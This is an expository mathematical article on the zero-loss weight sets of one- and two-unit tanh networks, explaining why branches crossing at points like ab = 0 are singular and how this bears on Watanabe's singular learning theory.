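# The set of true weights of a small two-layer network, and why it is singular where its branches cross

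## The network, the target and the set of true weights

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, in its formula. Training changes the weights until the function fits some data. Often many different weight settings give exactly the same function, and for the smallest networks one can write all of them down. In the space of weights, these settings may form a few isolated points, a line or a surface, or several lines or surfaces that cross. Standard statistical theory covers isolated points, but lines and surfaces need other tools, and the places where they cross need the most careful treatment.

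### The network and its data

The network takes one number x and returns one number:

f(x) = a₁σ(b₁x) + a₂σ(b₂x) + … + a_H σ(b_H x)

Each term is a hidden unit, which multiplies x by its input weight b, applies a fixed activation function σ, and multiplies the result by its output weight a. Here H is one or two. Some variants add a hidden bias c, which makes the unit aσ(bx + c), and an output bias d at the end.

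Two activation functions appear below. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/(e^z + e^−z), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. It is odd, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 2 tanh(x) and −2 tanh(−x) are the same function with different weights. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), has a corner at z = 0.

"Two-layer" here means one hidden layer followed by the output. Some papers also count the input and call the same network three-layer, including *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) for tanh networks and *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) for ReLU networks.

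The data come from a function f₀, the target. An input x falls uniformly at random in the interval [−1, 1], and the observed output is y = f₀(x) + Z, where the noise Z has a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. The target will be either the zero function or the function of a single hidden unit. A network with weights w predicts that y is normally distributed around f(x, w). The usual measure of how far this prediction lies from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the true probability density divided by the predicted one. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, writes out that logarithm for this kind of model:

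−Z(f − f₀) + ½(f − f₀)²

The noise averages to zero independently of x, so the first term drops out. What remains is the population loss

K(w) = ½ E[(f(x, w) − f₀(x))²],

where E is the average over inputs. Half the expected squared prediction error, noise included, is K + ½, and no choice of weights can remove the ½. The weight settings with K(w) = 0 are therefore the best possible ones. They form the true set, W₀.

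### From zero loss to equal functions

If K = 0, then f = f₀ at every input in [−1, 1]. K is an average of squares over that interval. If f and f₀ differed at some x in it, they would also differ on a short stretch around x, because both are continuous. The random input lands in that stretch with positive probability, so K would be positive.

Inputs outside the interval never occur in the data, and one might expect the two functions to be free to part company there. For tanh they cannot. The reason is that tanh is an analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series, the infinite polynomial whose coefficients come from the derivatives at that point. Around 0 the series is

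tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − 17z⁷/315 + …

and it converges for |z| < π/2. Other centres have series of their own.

Sums of analytic functions are analytic, so the difference g = f − f₀ is analytic on the whole line. At a point inside [−1, 1] close to the right-hand end, every derivative of g is zero because g is zero all around that point. Every term of the Taylor series there is therefore zero. The series equals g for some distance on either side of the point, so g is also zero a little past x = 1. The same step can be repeated from a new centre near the end of the longer interval. For a tanh network, each series equals g within a distance of at least π/(2B) from its centre, where B is the largest input weight in absolute value, counting the target's as well. Finitely many steps therefore extend the interval to any x. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh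 neural networks are a manifold*, use the same fact for networks with any number of inputs and outputs.

Smoothness alone would not be enough, because a smooth function can be zero on half the line and nonzero on the other half. One example is the function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and e^(−1/x) for x > 0, which has derivatives of every order everywhere.

ReLU has a corner at 0, so it is not analytic, and K = 0 guarantees agreement only on the inputs seen. For example, with a hidden bias, the unit ReLU(x − 2) is zero throughout [−1, 1] and so has zero loss against the zero target, but it equals 1 at x = 3. Without biases this problem does not arise, because every corner sits at x = 0. The network is then a straight line on each side of 0, and its values on [−1, 1] determine both slopes.

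### Analytic sets and smooth manifolds

An analytic set, or analytic variety, is a set that, near each of its points, consists of the common zeros of finitely many analytic functions. W₀ is the set where K vanishes, so it is analytic whenever K is an analytic function of the weights. For tanh networks, the functions can even be polynomials. Washino and Takahashi expand the activation function in its Taylor series and describe W₀ as the common zeros of finitely many polynomials in the weights.

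In the plane with coordinates u and v, the analytic set defined by u² + v² − 1 = 0 is a circle. The one defined by u² − v² = 0, which factors into (u − v)(u + v) = 0, is a pair of straight lines that cross at the origin.

The circle is a smooth manifold, a set that near each of its points looks like a smoothly bent piece of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space. An arc of length 0.01 on a circle of radius 1 strays from its chord by about 0.0000125, roughly 1/800 of its length, and shorter arcs are straighter still. The pair of lines also looks like a line near every point except the origin, where it looks like the same X at any magnification. Both sets are defined by polynomial equations of degree two, so even a simple, smooth equation can have a zero set that is not a smooth manifold.

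The simplest network already gives an X of this sort: one tanh unit and the zero target have the true set ab = 0.

### Where the question comes from

Classical statistics assumes a single true weight setting, around which K curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls the true distribution regular for a model when K has one minimiser and its matrix of second derivatives there is positive definite. For the network above, this matrix at a true setting is the Fisher information matrix, with entries E[(∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ)]. Regularity requires it to be invertible. If it has a zero eigenvalue, moving the weights in some direction leaves the output unchanged to first order, and K has zero curvature in that direction.

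Under these conditions, the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data, approaches a normal distribution, and with d weights and n data points the expected error of Bayesian prediction falls like d/(2n). The Cramér–Rao inequality uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix to give a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. The standard requirements for applying it, as given in *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017), are a one-to-one map from parameters to distributions and a positive definite Fisher matrix.

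Tanh networks sometimes come close to meeting the conditions for classical methods. Take two hidden units and the target 3 tanh(x) + tanh(2x). The setting (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (3, 1, 1, 2) is true. Swapping the two units gives another true setting, and so does reversing the signs of both weights in either unit. Together these changes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 true settings, and there are no others. Bioli and colleagues recall that when no unit is redundant, a network's function determines its weights up to such swaps and sign changes. They also cite an earlier theorem that the Fisher matrix of a sigmoidal network with one hidden layer is positive definite exactly when no unit is redundant. So W₀ consists of eight separate points, each at the bottom of an ordinary bowl, and a statistician can use classical methods near any one of them.

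When the target needs fewer units than the network has, the spare unit's weights can take many values without affecting the output, so W₀ contains whole curves or surfaces. That is the reason for studying the zero function and one-unit targets.

Sumio Watanabe studied this case around 1999. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* he remarked that for models whose true parameter is not unique, W₀ is in general "not a manifold but an analytic set with singular points". He then proved an asymptotic law for Bayesian learning that holds at such sets, in which the classical d/2 is replaced by a number that depends on the geometry of K near W₀, now known as the learning coefficient. His worked example was a network of two tanh units, without biases, learning the zero function. *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* followed in *Neural Computation* in 2001.

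The statement has since become a standard opening for work on the subject. *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, by Wei, Murfet and colleagues, introduces neural networks as models whose true set is an analytic variety but not a manifold. The words "in general" in Watanabe's version matter, because the eight points above do form a manifold, of dimension zero. One has to work out whether a particular network and target give a crossing.

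### Why the inputs are bounded

Watanabe's 1999 theorem requires the logarithm of the density ratio to have a Taylor series in the weights whose radius of convergence is at least some positive number that is the same for every data point. He noted that this condition always holds when the data are confined to a bounded region. In the present model, unbounded inputs violate the condition, but unbounded noise in y does not, because y never enters the tanh.

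One tanh unit with the zero target is enough to see why. The loss is K = ½a² E[tanh²(bx)], and

tanh²(z) = z² − (2/3)z⁴ + (17/45)z⁶ − (62/315)z⁸ + …

To get the series of K in b, put z = bx and average each power of x. With x uniform on [−1, 1] the average of x^(2k) is 1/(2k + 1), and

K = ½a² (b²/3 − 2b⁴/15 + 17b⁶/315 − …),

which converges for |b| < π/2. With standard normal inputs the average of x^(2k) is instead 1·3·5···(2k − 1), and the series becomes

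½a² (b² − 2b⁴ + (17/3)b⁶ − (62/3)b⁸ + (1382/15)b¹⁰ − …).

Successive coefficients grow by factors of 2, 2.8, 3.6 and 4.5. These factors increase without limit, so the terms eventually grow without bound for any b other than 0, and the radius of convergence is zero. K has derivatives of every order at b = 0, but it is not analytic there.

The cause is that tanh(z) becomes infinite at the complex number z = πi/2, as the expansion at that point in Wolfram Research's *Tanh* shows. So tanh(bx), as a function of b, becomes infinite at b = πi/(2x). For inputs of size at most 1, these points are at least π/2 from every real b. Normally distributed inputs can be arbitrarily large, so the points come arbitrarily close to b = 0. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contains a similar lemma, which states that a certain average over inputs is analytic in the weights if the inputs lie in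 a compact set and the activation is bounded and analytic.

None of this alters the true set of a tanh network. A normal distribution gives positive probability to every interval, so K = 0 again implies f = f₀ on the whole line, and W₀ is the same set of weights as before. (For ReLU units with biases it can shrink, since normal inputs would expose ReLU(x − 2).) Nor does it put the problem out of reach. According to Watanabe's 2022 review, the theory still goes through if K is an analytic function multiplied by a positive one. For the single tanh unit such a factorisation is at hand:

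K = a²b² · ½E[(tanh(bx)/b)²]

The second factor is positive for every b, including b = 0, where it takes its limiting value ½E[x²]. The product is therefore zero exactly where the first factor, a polynomial, is zero.

Still, normal inputs are common in practice, and Wei and colleagues use them in their experiments. Bounded inputs avoid the extra step, and Kurumadani assumes them too. With x in [−1, 1], K is analytic in the weights of every tanh network considered here, so we can use its Taylor series directly.

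## One tanh unit and the zero function

The smallest network has one hidden unit and no biases, f(x) = a tanh(bx). Each choice of weights (a, b) is a point in the plane. The target is the zero function, so the observed outputs are pure noise and the best network returns 0 for every input.

A setting with a = 0 does this whatever b is. A setting with b = 0 does it whatever a is, because tanh(0) = 0. In either case the unit is idle: it contributes nothing to the output. If both weights differ from zero, then f(1) = a tanh(b) is nonzero, since tanh is zero only at 0. The true set is therefore

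W₀ = {(a, b) : ab = 0},

the two axes of the plane, which cross at the origin.

The Taylor series gives the same answer by a route that also works for larger networks:

a tanh(bx) = ab·x − (ab³/3)x³ + (2ab⁵/15)x⁵ − …

The function is zero exactly when every coefficient is zero, that is, when ab, ab³, ab⁵ and so on are all zero. With one unit, this happens exactly when ab = 0, because ab is a factor of all the others. Kurumadani expands networks with any number of units in this way, for any analytic activation function that is zero at 0. Examples are the sine, the arctangent and the "swish" function z/(1 + e^(−z)), and the true set of a single unit with any of these is the same cross.

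Every point of the cross gives the zero function, whereas each nonzero function a tanh(bx) comes from just two settings, (a, b) and (−a, −b). Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, merge all the settings that give the same function into a single point. This shrinks the whole cross to one point, the only place where the increasing functions (ab > 0) and the decreasing ones (ab < 0) meet.

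### The loss in closed form

For uniform inputs, the average in K = ½a² E[tanh²(bx)] has a simple formula. The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), so the derivative of x − tanh(bx)/b with respect to x is tanh²(bx). Since tanh² is even, its average over [−1, 1] equals its integral from 0 to 1, which gives

K(a, b) = ½a²(1 − tanh(b)/b).

At b = 0 the ratio tanh(b)/b takes its limiting value 1, and K is zero there, as it should be. For small b, the first term of the series in the previous section gives

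K ≈ a²b²/6.

The table compares the two formulas, first at three points on the cross and then at seven points off it.

| a | b | K | a²b²/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000166 | 0.0000167 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00166 | 0.00167 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00119 | 0.00167 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0647 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.400 | 4.17 |

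The points (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.1) are equally far from the nearest line, but K is a hundred times smaller at (0.1, 0.1) because that point is close to both lines. The approximation a²b²/6 is accurate to within half a per cent at b = 0.1 but fails for large b, where tanh(bx) is close to 1 or −1 for most inputs. As b increases, K levels off at ½a², while a²b²/6 keeps growing.

Three rows of the table have ab = 1, and K differs between them, so the loss depends on more than the product of the weights. The positive factor that multiplies a²b² in the previous section accounts for the difference. In closed form, that factorisation is

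K = a²b² h(b), with h(b) = (1 − tanh(b)/b)/(2b²).

The factor h falls as b grows, from 1/6 at b = 0 to 0.119 at b = 1 and 0.016 at b = 5.

One can even absorb h into the coordinates. Put v = b√h(b). This v rises steadily with b, from −0.707 at one extreme to 0.707 at the other, so it labels the input weights as well as b does. In terms of a and v, the loss is exactly

K = a²v².

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, bases the general theory on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. For any analytic loss of this kind, the theorem gives a change of variables that makes K, near each point, a product of even powers of the coordinates, a form called a normal crossing. In general, the change of variables is one-to-one only away from W₀, and it may spread a single true setting over a curve or surface, which isn't necessary for the single tanh unit.

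### Adding a hidden bias

Now let the unit have a hidden bias, f(x) = a tanh(bx + c), so that the weights (a, b, c) fill three-dimensional space. If a = 0, the output is zero for every b and c. If a is not zero, then bx + c must be zero for every input. Taking x = 0 gives c = 0, and x = 1 then gives b = 0. So

W₀ = {a = 0} ∪ {b = c = 0}.

The first branch is a plane and the second is a line, the a-axis, which pierces the plane at the origin.

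A zero input weight alone no longer makes the unit output zero. With b = 0 the unit returns the constant a tanh(c), and at (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 0.5) this constant is 0.462 and the loss is 0.107. The old cross still appears in the (a, b) plane when c is fixed at 0, but only the line a = 0 remains when c is fixed at any other value, however small.

The same integration as before gives the loss,

K = ½a²(1 − [tanh(c + b) − tanh(c − b)]/(2b)),

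and near b = c = 0 it is approximately

K ≈ ½a²(c² + b²/3).

The bracket is a sum of squares, so it is zero only when b and c are both zero. The second branch is therefore a line, along which only a varies.

### Adding an output bias

With an output bias, the network is f(x) = a tanh(bx + c) + d and has four weights. The output bias can cancel a constant, so settings with b = 0 and c ≠ 0 become true again if d = −a tanh(c).

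The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to the output, this gives

K = ½m² + ½a² Var[tanh(bx + c)],

where m is the average output. Both terms must be zero. The variance of tanh(bx + c) is zero only if b = 0, because otherwise the unit responds differently to different inputs. So a = 0 or b = 0, as in the network without biases. If a = 0, then m = d, and d must be zero. If b = 0, then m = d + a tanh(c), and d must equal −a tanh(c). The true set is

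W₀ = {a = 0, d = 0} ∪ {b = 0, d = −a tanh(c)}.

The first branch is a plane on which b and c are free, and the second is a curved surface on which a and c are free. They meet along the line a = b = d = 0, where c can take any value.

For each fixed c, W₀ consists of two perpendicular lines through the origin in the remaining coordinates a, b and d. One line is the b-axis. The other lies in the plane of a and d and has slope −tanh(c), which is 0 at c = 0 and −0.762 at c = 1. W₀ is therefore a stack of crosses, one for each c, with one arm that tilts as c changes.

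Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, describes the set of equivalent weights for any number of such units. For one unit and the zero function, the general theorem reduces to these two surfaces. The proof uses an algorithm that removes redundant units step by step. When a unit has b = 0, the algorithm adds its constant output to d and sets a and c to zero. When a unit has a = 0, the algorithm sets b and c to zero. Here both cases end at the origin. Farrugia-Roberts turns these steps into paths that stay in the true set. From (a, b, c, d) = (2, 0, 1, −1.523), for example, one straight segment takes a and d to zero together, and a second takes c to zero. Any two true settings are therefore connected by a path through the origin.

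The output bias also makes the loss nearly flat in places far from W₀. One example is (a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 5, −1). Every point of the first branch has a = 0 and every point of the second has b = 0, so this setting is at least a distance 1 from all true settings, but its loss is only about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. With c = 5, the unit is on the flat part of tanh and returns almost exactly 1 for every input in [−1, 1], and d cancels the 1. Each further increase of c by 1 divides the loss by about 55. Bioli and colleagues note that networks can approach the zero function while their weights go to infinity, and increasing c in this way is a simple case. Without the output bias, a small loss implies that the weights are close to one of the branches.

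An output bias matters even more for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), another common S-shaped activation. It equals ½ at z = 0, so a logistic unit without biases returns a/2 when b = 0, and its true set for the zero target is only the line a = 0. Adding the output bias d restores the second branch, b = 0 and d = −a/2, and the crossing. Bioli and colleagues extend their results to logistic networks with biases using the identity 1/(1 + e^(−z)) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2, which amounts to a linear change of weights.

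### Several inputs

With N inputs and no bias, the unit has an input weight for each input, b = (b₁, …, b_N), and the network is

f(x) = a tanh(b₁x₁ + … + b_N x_N).

Let each input be uniform on [−1, 1], independently of the others. If a and b are both nonzero, the sum inside tanh is nonzero for almost every x. So W₀ again consists of {a = 0} and {b = 0}, but the second condition now means that all N input weights are zero. The first branch has dimension N and the second is a line. They meet at the origin of a space with N + 1 dimensions. For weights b near zero,

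K ≈ a²(b₁² + … + b_N²)/6.

For N = 2 this is a plane and a line. One input with a hidden bias gives the same set, because the bias is the weight of a second input that always equals 1.

This holds only if the inputs vary in every direction. If N = 2 but the second input always equals the first, the weighted sum inside the tanh is (b₁ + b₂)x₁. The true set is then the pair of planes a = 0 and b₁ + b₂ = 0, which cross along a line. Kurumadani also points out that degenerate input distributions need separate treatment.

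More inputs also change how the nonzero functions are connected. With one input, every continuous path from an increasing function to a decreasing one passes through the zero function. With two inputs, rotating the vector b by half a turn, from b to −b, reverses the function without passing through zero. Bioli and colleagues prove that, for networks with biases and no redundant units, the functions of n-unit networks form n + 1 separate pieces when there is one input and one output, and a single piece in all other cases.

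Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, study a simpler, related model with output a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) for fixed functions e₁, …, e_N. For the zero target, its true set is again {a = 0 or b = 0}. They remark that new weights w_j = ab_j turn the model into ordinary linear regression, in which the only true setting is w = 0. The functions are the same, so the crossing comes entirely from writing each coefficient as a product. For a tanh unit, the product ab does not determine the function a tanh(bx). For example, 2 tanh(x/2) and tanh(x) both have ab = 1, but at x = 1 they equal 0.924 and 0.762.

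### A target that needs the unit

Now return to one input and no biases, and let the data come from A tanh(Bx), with A and B both nonzero. Equal functions have equal Taylor coefficients, so a true setting satisfies

ab = AB and ab³ = AB³.

Since AB is not zero, dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = B². If b = B, then a = A, and if b = −B, then a = −A. The true set is therefore two isolated points, (A, B) and (−A, −B). If the network also has biases, the uniqueness result of Bioli and colleagues implies that there are still only two points, both with c = d = 0.

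Neither point is singular. The derivatives of the output with respect to a and b at (A, B) are tanh(Bx) and Ax(1 − tanh²(Bx)). For large x the second approaches zero and the first does not, so neither is a multiple of the other, and every small change in the weights changes the output to first order. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves the corresponding statement for tanh networks with several layers, under suitable conditions on the weights.

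The loss around each point is therefore an ordinary bowl, though sometimes a very long one. For A = B = 1, the matrix of second derivatives of K has eigenvalues of about 0.362 and 0.0021, so the curvature of K is about 170 times greater in one direction than in the other. Moving in the shallow direction raises a and lowers b, which leaves the function nearly unchanged on [−1, 1].

The weights cannot grow without bound here, though they could for the zero target. Bioli and colleagues prove that weights stay bounded when networks approach a function that needs all their hidden units. So even with both biases, a very small loss means the weights are close to one of the two true points.

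The cross ab = 0 has not disappeared from the plane of weights. On it the network still returns zero, so the loss has the same value at every point of the cross,

½A²(1 − tanh(B)/B).

For A = B = 1 this is 0.119. The two true points lie in opposite quadrants, so every path between them passes through the cross and reaches that height.

The height is proportional to A². For A = 0.01 and B = 1, it is 0.0000119. With n data points, the expected log-likelihood ratio between a true setting and the cross is n times the height, so in this example it reaches 1 at about 84,000 points. Watanabe and Amari consider a target whose output weight shrinks like 1/√n. The expected ratio then stays the same as n grows, and the target never becomes clearly distinguishable from the zero function.

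## Why the crossing point is a singularity

With one tanh unit and the zero target, the true set is the cross ab = 0. Near (2, 0) the cross is a piece of the a-axis, and near (0, 3) it is a piece of the b-axis. The two axes meet at the origin, and we need an exact definition to prove that this makes the origin different.

Diesse (2019), in *On local real algebraic geometry and applications to kinematics*, calls a point p of a set in n-dimensional space a manifold point if the set is the graph of a smooth function near p, meaning that some d of the n coordinates vary freely and the others are infinitely differentiable functions of them. The dimension of the set at p is d, which is 0 if p is an isolated point and n if the set fills the space around p. A singular point is a point of the set that is not a manifold point.

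Some definitions, such as the one in *Smooth connectivity in real algebraic varieties* (2024), also require d to equal the largest dimension found anywhere in the set. For two crossing lines, the crossing is the only singular point under either definition. The definitions give different results for the unit with a hidden bias, whose true set is a plane and a line that pierces it. Under the stricter definition, every point of the line is singular, even (2, 0, 0), where the set is straight. Under Diesse's definition, which we use here, only the point where the line meets the plane is singular.

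By the definition, the origin is a singular point of the cross. Near the origin, b is not a function of a, because the set contains (0, b) for every small b. Likewise, a is not a function of b, because the set contains (a, 0) for every small a. The origin is also not an isolated point, and the cross does not fill the plane around it.

### Pieces, directions and gradients

There are three other proofs, and they extend to other sets in different ways.

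The cross is not a manifold at the origin, which can be proved by counting pieces. Inside any small circle around the origin, removing the origin splits the cross into four disconnected pieces, one for each arm. Removing a point from the middle of a short curve would leave two pieces, removing one from a small patch of surface would leave one piece, and removing an isolated point would leave nothing. Because this argument does not use derivatives, it also rules out curves with sharp corners, and it shows that no continuous bending or stretching turns the cross into a line.

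Tangent directions give another proof. A vector v is a tangent direction at p if points pₖ of the set approach p and some positive numbers tₖ make tₖ(pₖ − p) approach v. These vectors form the tangent cone at p. At a manifold point of dimension d, the tangent cone is the ordinary d-dimensional tangent space, so the sum of two tangent directions is again a tangent direction. For the cross at the origin, each pₖ = (aₖ, bₖ) has aₖbₖ = 0. Then (tₖaₖ)(tₖbₖ) = 0, so the limit v = (v₁, v₂) satisfies v₁v₂ = 0. Every vector on either axis occurs as a limit, so the tangent cone is the cross itself. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum (1, 1), so it is not a vector space, and the origin is not a manifold point.

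Engineers meet the same situation in mechanisms. Diesse (2018), in *Configuration Space Singularities of The Delta Manipulator*, describes a crank-slider. One rod turns about a fixed joint A, and a second rod connects its far end B to a joint C that slides along a rail through A. Suppose both rods have length l, A is at the origin and the rail is the x-axis. The positions then satisfy

x_B² + y_B² = l² and (x_C − x_B)² + y_B² = l².

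Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x_C(x_C − 2x_B) = 0, which is again a product. Either C stays at A while B circles around it, or C slides back and forth with x_C = 2x_B. Both motions are possible when B is directly above A. The mechanism has one degree of freedom, but the two motions have independent velocities there, so its set of positions is not a single smooth curve near that point.

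A third proof uses the gradient. The function ab has gradient (b, a), which is (0, 2) at the point (2, 0). Wherever the gradient is nonzero, the implicit function theorem lets us solve ab = 0 for one coordinate near that point, so the set is a smooth curve there. This covers every point of the cross except the origin, where the gradient is zero and the theorem does not apply.

A zero gradient alone does not prove that a point is singular. To complete the proof, suppose the cross were a smooth curve b = ψ(a) near the origin. The function b − ψ(a) would then be zero on the cross and have the nonzero gradient (−ψ′(0), 1) at the origin. But a function that is zero on both axes does not change along either of them, so both of its partial derivatives at the origin are zero. This is a contradiction, and the same argument excludes a curve a = ψ(b).

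### A plane with a line, and two surfaces

With a hidden bias, the true set is the plane a = 0 together with the line b = c = 0. Deleting the origin, where they cross, leaves three pieces, the punctured plane and two half-lines. Near the origin, a smooth curve would leave two pieces and a smooth surface one, so counting the pieces still shows that the origin is singular. The tangent directions there also show this, because they include (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) but not their sum, and so don't form a vector space.

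The gradient argument now needs two functions, ab and ac, with gradients (b, a, 0) and (c, 0, a). In general, a smooth set of dimension d in n-dimensional space should have n − d independent gradients, one for each equation needed to describe it. Away from the origin, there is one on the plane, as there should be for a surface in three dimensions, and there are two on the line, as there should be for a curve. At the origin both gradients are zero, which would be right only if the set filled the space.

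In this rule, d has to be the dimension of the set near the point being tested. Diesse gives the equations (z − 1)xy = 0 and z(z − 1) = 0, whose solutions are the plane z = 1 together with the x-axis and the y-axis. Near the origin the set is two crossing lines, so there should be two independent gradients there, but there is only one. One would be the correct number for a plane, but the plane is a distance 1 from the origin.

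With an output bias as well, the true set consists of two surfaces, {a = 0, d = 0} and {b = 0, d = −a tanh(c)}, where d is now the bias. They cross along the line a = b = d = 0. The new coordinate e = d + a tanh(c) removes the tilt described earlier. It is zero on both surfaces, and the whole set becomes

e = 0 and ab = 0, with c free.

Deleting one crossing point from these surfaces leaves the rest connected, just as it would for a smooth surface, so counting the pieces no longer reveals the singularity. Deleting the whole crossing line does reveal it, because four half-surfaces remain, whereas a curve through a small patch of smooth surface cuts the patch in two. A rigorous version of this argument needs the Jordan curve theorem. The argument from tangent directions needs no change, because the tangent cone contains the a and b directions but not their sum. The gradient argument now requires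 4 − 2 = 2 independent gradients, because the surfaces are two-dimensional and lie in four dimensions. Away from the crossing, the gradients of ab and e are independent. On the crossing line the gradient of ab is zero and only that of e remains, so a point can be singular even though one of the gradients there is not zero.

### When a zero gradient is misleading

The zeros of the population loss K also form the cross, but the gradient of K does not distinguish the crossing point from the other points on it. K is never negative, so it has a minimum at every true setting, and its gradient is zero on the whole cross. A test based on this gradient would wrongly classify even (2, 0) as singular.

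The difficulty is choosing the right function. The analytic functions that vanish on a set near a point form an ideal, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by any analytic function, gives another. If a function is zero on both axes, its Taylor series has no terms in a alone or b alone, so the function is ab times an analytic function. Thus ab generates the ideal. The loss K = a²b²h(b) is in the ideal but does not generate it, because ab is not a multiple of K.

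Diesse proves an exact criterion for sets defined by polynomials, stated in the language of rings. In terms of gradients, a point p is a manifold point exactly when n − d of the analytic functions that vanish on the set near p have independent gradients at p.

The six equations in the table show why one has to consider all of these functions. In each case the function that defines the set has zero gradient at the origin.

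| Equation | Pieces left without the origin | Tangent cone at the origin | The origin is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab = 0 | 4 | two lines | singular |
| a² = 0 | 2 | a line | a manifold point |
| y² = x³ | 2 | a half-line | singular |
| y(y − x²) = 0 | 4 | a line | singular |
| y³ + 2x²y − x⁴ = 0 | 2 | a line | a manifold point |
| y³ = x¹⁰ | 2 | a line | singular |

The gradient of a² is zero everywhere on the line a = 0, but the line is smooth, because the function a also vanishes on it and has gradient (1, 0). This case arises for a logistic unit without biases, because its loss against the zero target is a² times a positive function.

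The gradient of a sum of squares can also vanish where the solution set is smooth. In three dimensions, the real solutions of x² + y² = 0 form the z-axis, a smooth line, but the gradient of x² + y² is zero everywhere on it. Describing the line by the two equations x = 0 and y = 0 gives the two independent gradients needed to show that it is smooth. The hidden-bias network has such a line at b = c = 0, since its loss nearby is about ½a²(c² + b²/3). Over the complex numbers, x² + y² factors into (x + iy)(x − iy), so the solutions form two planes that intersect along the z-axis. *Bialynicki-Birula theory, Morse-Bott theory, and resolution of singularities for analytic spaces* (2022) gives a related example, in which the complex solutions are two crossing lines but the only real solution is the point where they cross.

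The curve y² = x³ is a cusp. It consists of the points (t², t³), one for each real t, so it is topologically a line, and deleting the origin leaves two pieces, as deleting a point from a line does. But x is never negative on the curve, so its tangent cone at the origin is a half-line that contains (1, 0) but not (−1, 0). The tangent cone at a smooth point is a vector space, and a half-line is not, so the origin is a singularity. Solving for x gives x = y^(2/3), whose graph becomes infinitely steep at y = 0. For example, x is 10 times y at y = 0.001 and 100 times y at y = 0.000001.

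The reverse is true of y(y − x²) = 0, which consists of a parabola and its tangent line at the origin. Both branches leave the origin in the same directions, so the tangent cone is a single line, but four arms of the curve meet there.

The curve y³ + 2x²y − x⁴ = 0 is the most instructive of the six. To see its shape, substitute y = x²z:

x⁶z³ + 2x⁴z − x⁴ = x⁴(x²z³ + 2z − 1) = 0.

For each x, the expression x²z³ + 2z − 1 increases steadily with z, because its derivative 3x²z² + 2 is at least 2. So it has exactly one real root z(x), which depends analytically on x and equals ½ at x = 0. The whole curve is therefore the graph

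y = x²z(x) = x²/2 − x⁴/16 + …,

which near the origin looks like an ordinary parabola.

The zero gradient here does not come from a clumsy choice of polynomial. Diesse shows that every polynomial that vanishes on this curve is a multiple of the given one, so all of them have zero gradient at the origin. Analytic functions offer more, and Diesse explains the example by a factorisation. With the signs worked out, it is

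x⁴ − 2x²y − y³ = (x² − y(1 + √(1 + y)))(x² − y(1 − √(1 + y))).

Near the origin, the second factor is about x² + y²/2, so for real x and y it is zero only at the origin. The first factor, whose gradient at the origin is (0, −2), therefore describes the real curve there by itself. In complex coordinates, the second factor is also zero along two branches through the origin, close to y = ±i√2·x.

The last curve in the table, y³ = x¹⁰, also looks smooth. It is the graph of y = x^(10/3). The first three derivatives are continuous, but the fourth is proportional to x^(−2/3) and becomes infinite at 0. Diesse uses this curve to show that a picture can be very deceptive, since only algebra distinguishes it from the previous curve.

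Another precaution is to choose the functions separately at each point. *Segre-Degenerate Points Form a Semianalytic Set* (2021) constructs a surface in three dimensions that is singular only at the origin. Yet every analytic function that is defined around the origin and vanishes on the surface has zero gradient along a whole line through the origin. Proving that the surface is smooth at the other points of that line requires functions that are analytic near those points but not at the origin.

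Because of examples like these, *On Nash images of Euclidean spaces* (2015) uses "regular" and "singular" for the algebraic test, and "smooth" and "non-smooth" for the shape of the set. In those terms, the origin is a singular but smooth point of the curve y³ + 2x²y − x⁴ = 0. For the cross, the two distinctions agree because ab generates all the functions that vanish on it.

### What an analytic set still guarantees

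An analytic set can have singular points, but near every point it is a union of finitely many smooth manifolds. The cross, for example, consists of the origin and four open half-axes.

Sets defined by smooth functions have no such guarantee. The function e^(−1/x²) sin(1/x), set to 0 at x = 0, has derivatives of every order, but its zeros ±1/π, ±1/(2π), ±1/(3π), … accumulate at the origin. Whitney proved that every closed set is the zero set of some smooth function. For tanh networks with bounded inputs, K is analytic, so infinitely many branches cannot accumulate at a true setting.

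Analytic sets also have a conical shape near each point, as *On Milnor's Fibration Theorem and Its Offspring* discusses for both real and complex sets. If we join p by straight segments to every point where the set meets a small sphere around p, we get a cone, and the part of the set inside the sphere can be continuously deformed into that cone. The cross meets a small circle in four points. The plane with a line through it meets a small sphere in a circle and two poles. The cusp meets a small circle in two points, as a line does, so counting pieces does not detect the cusp.

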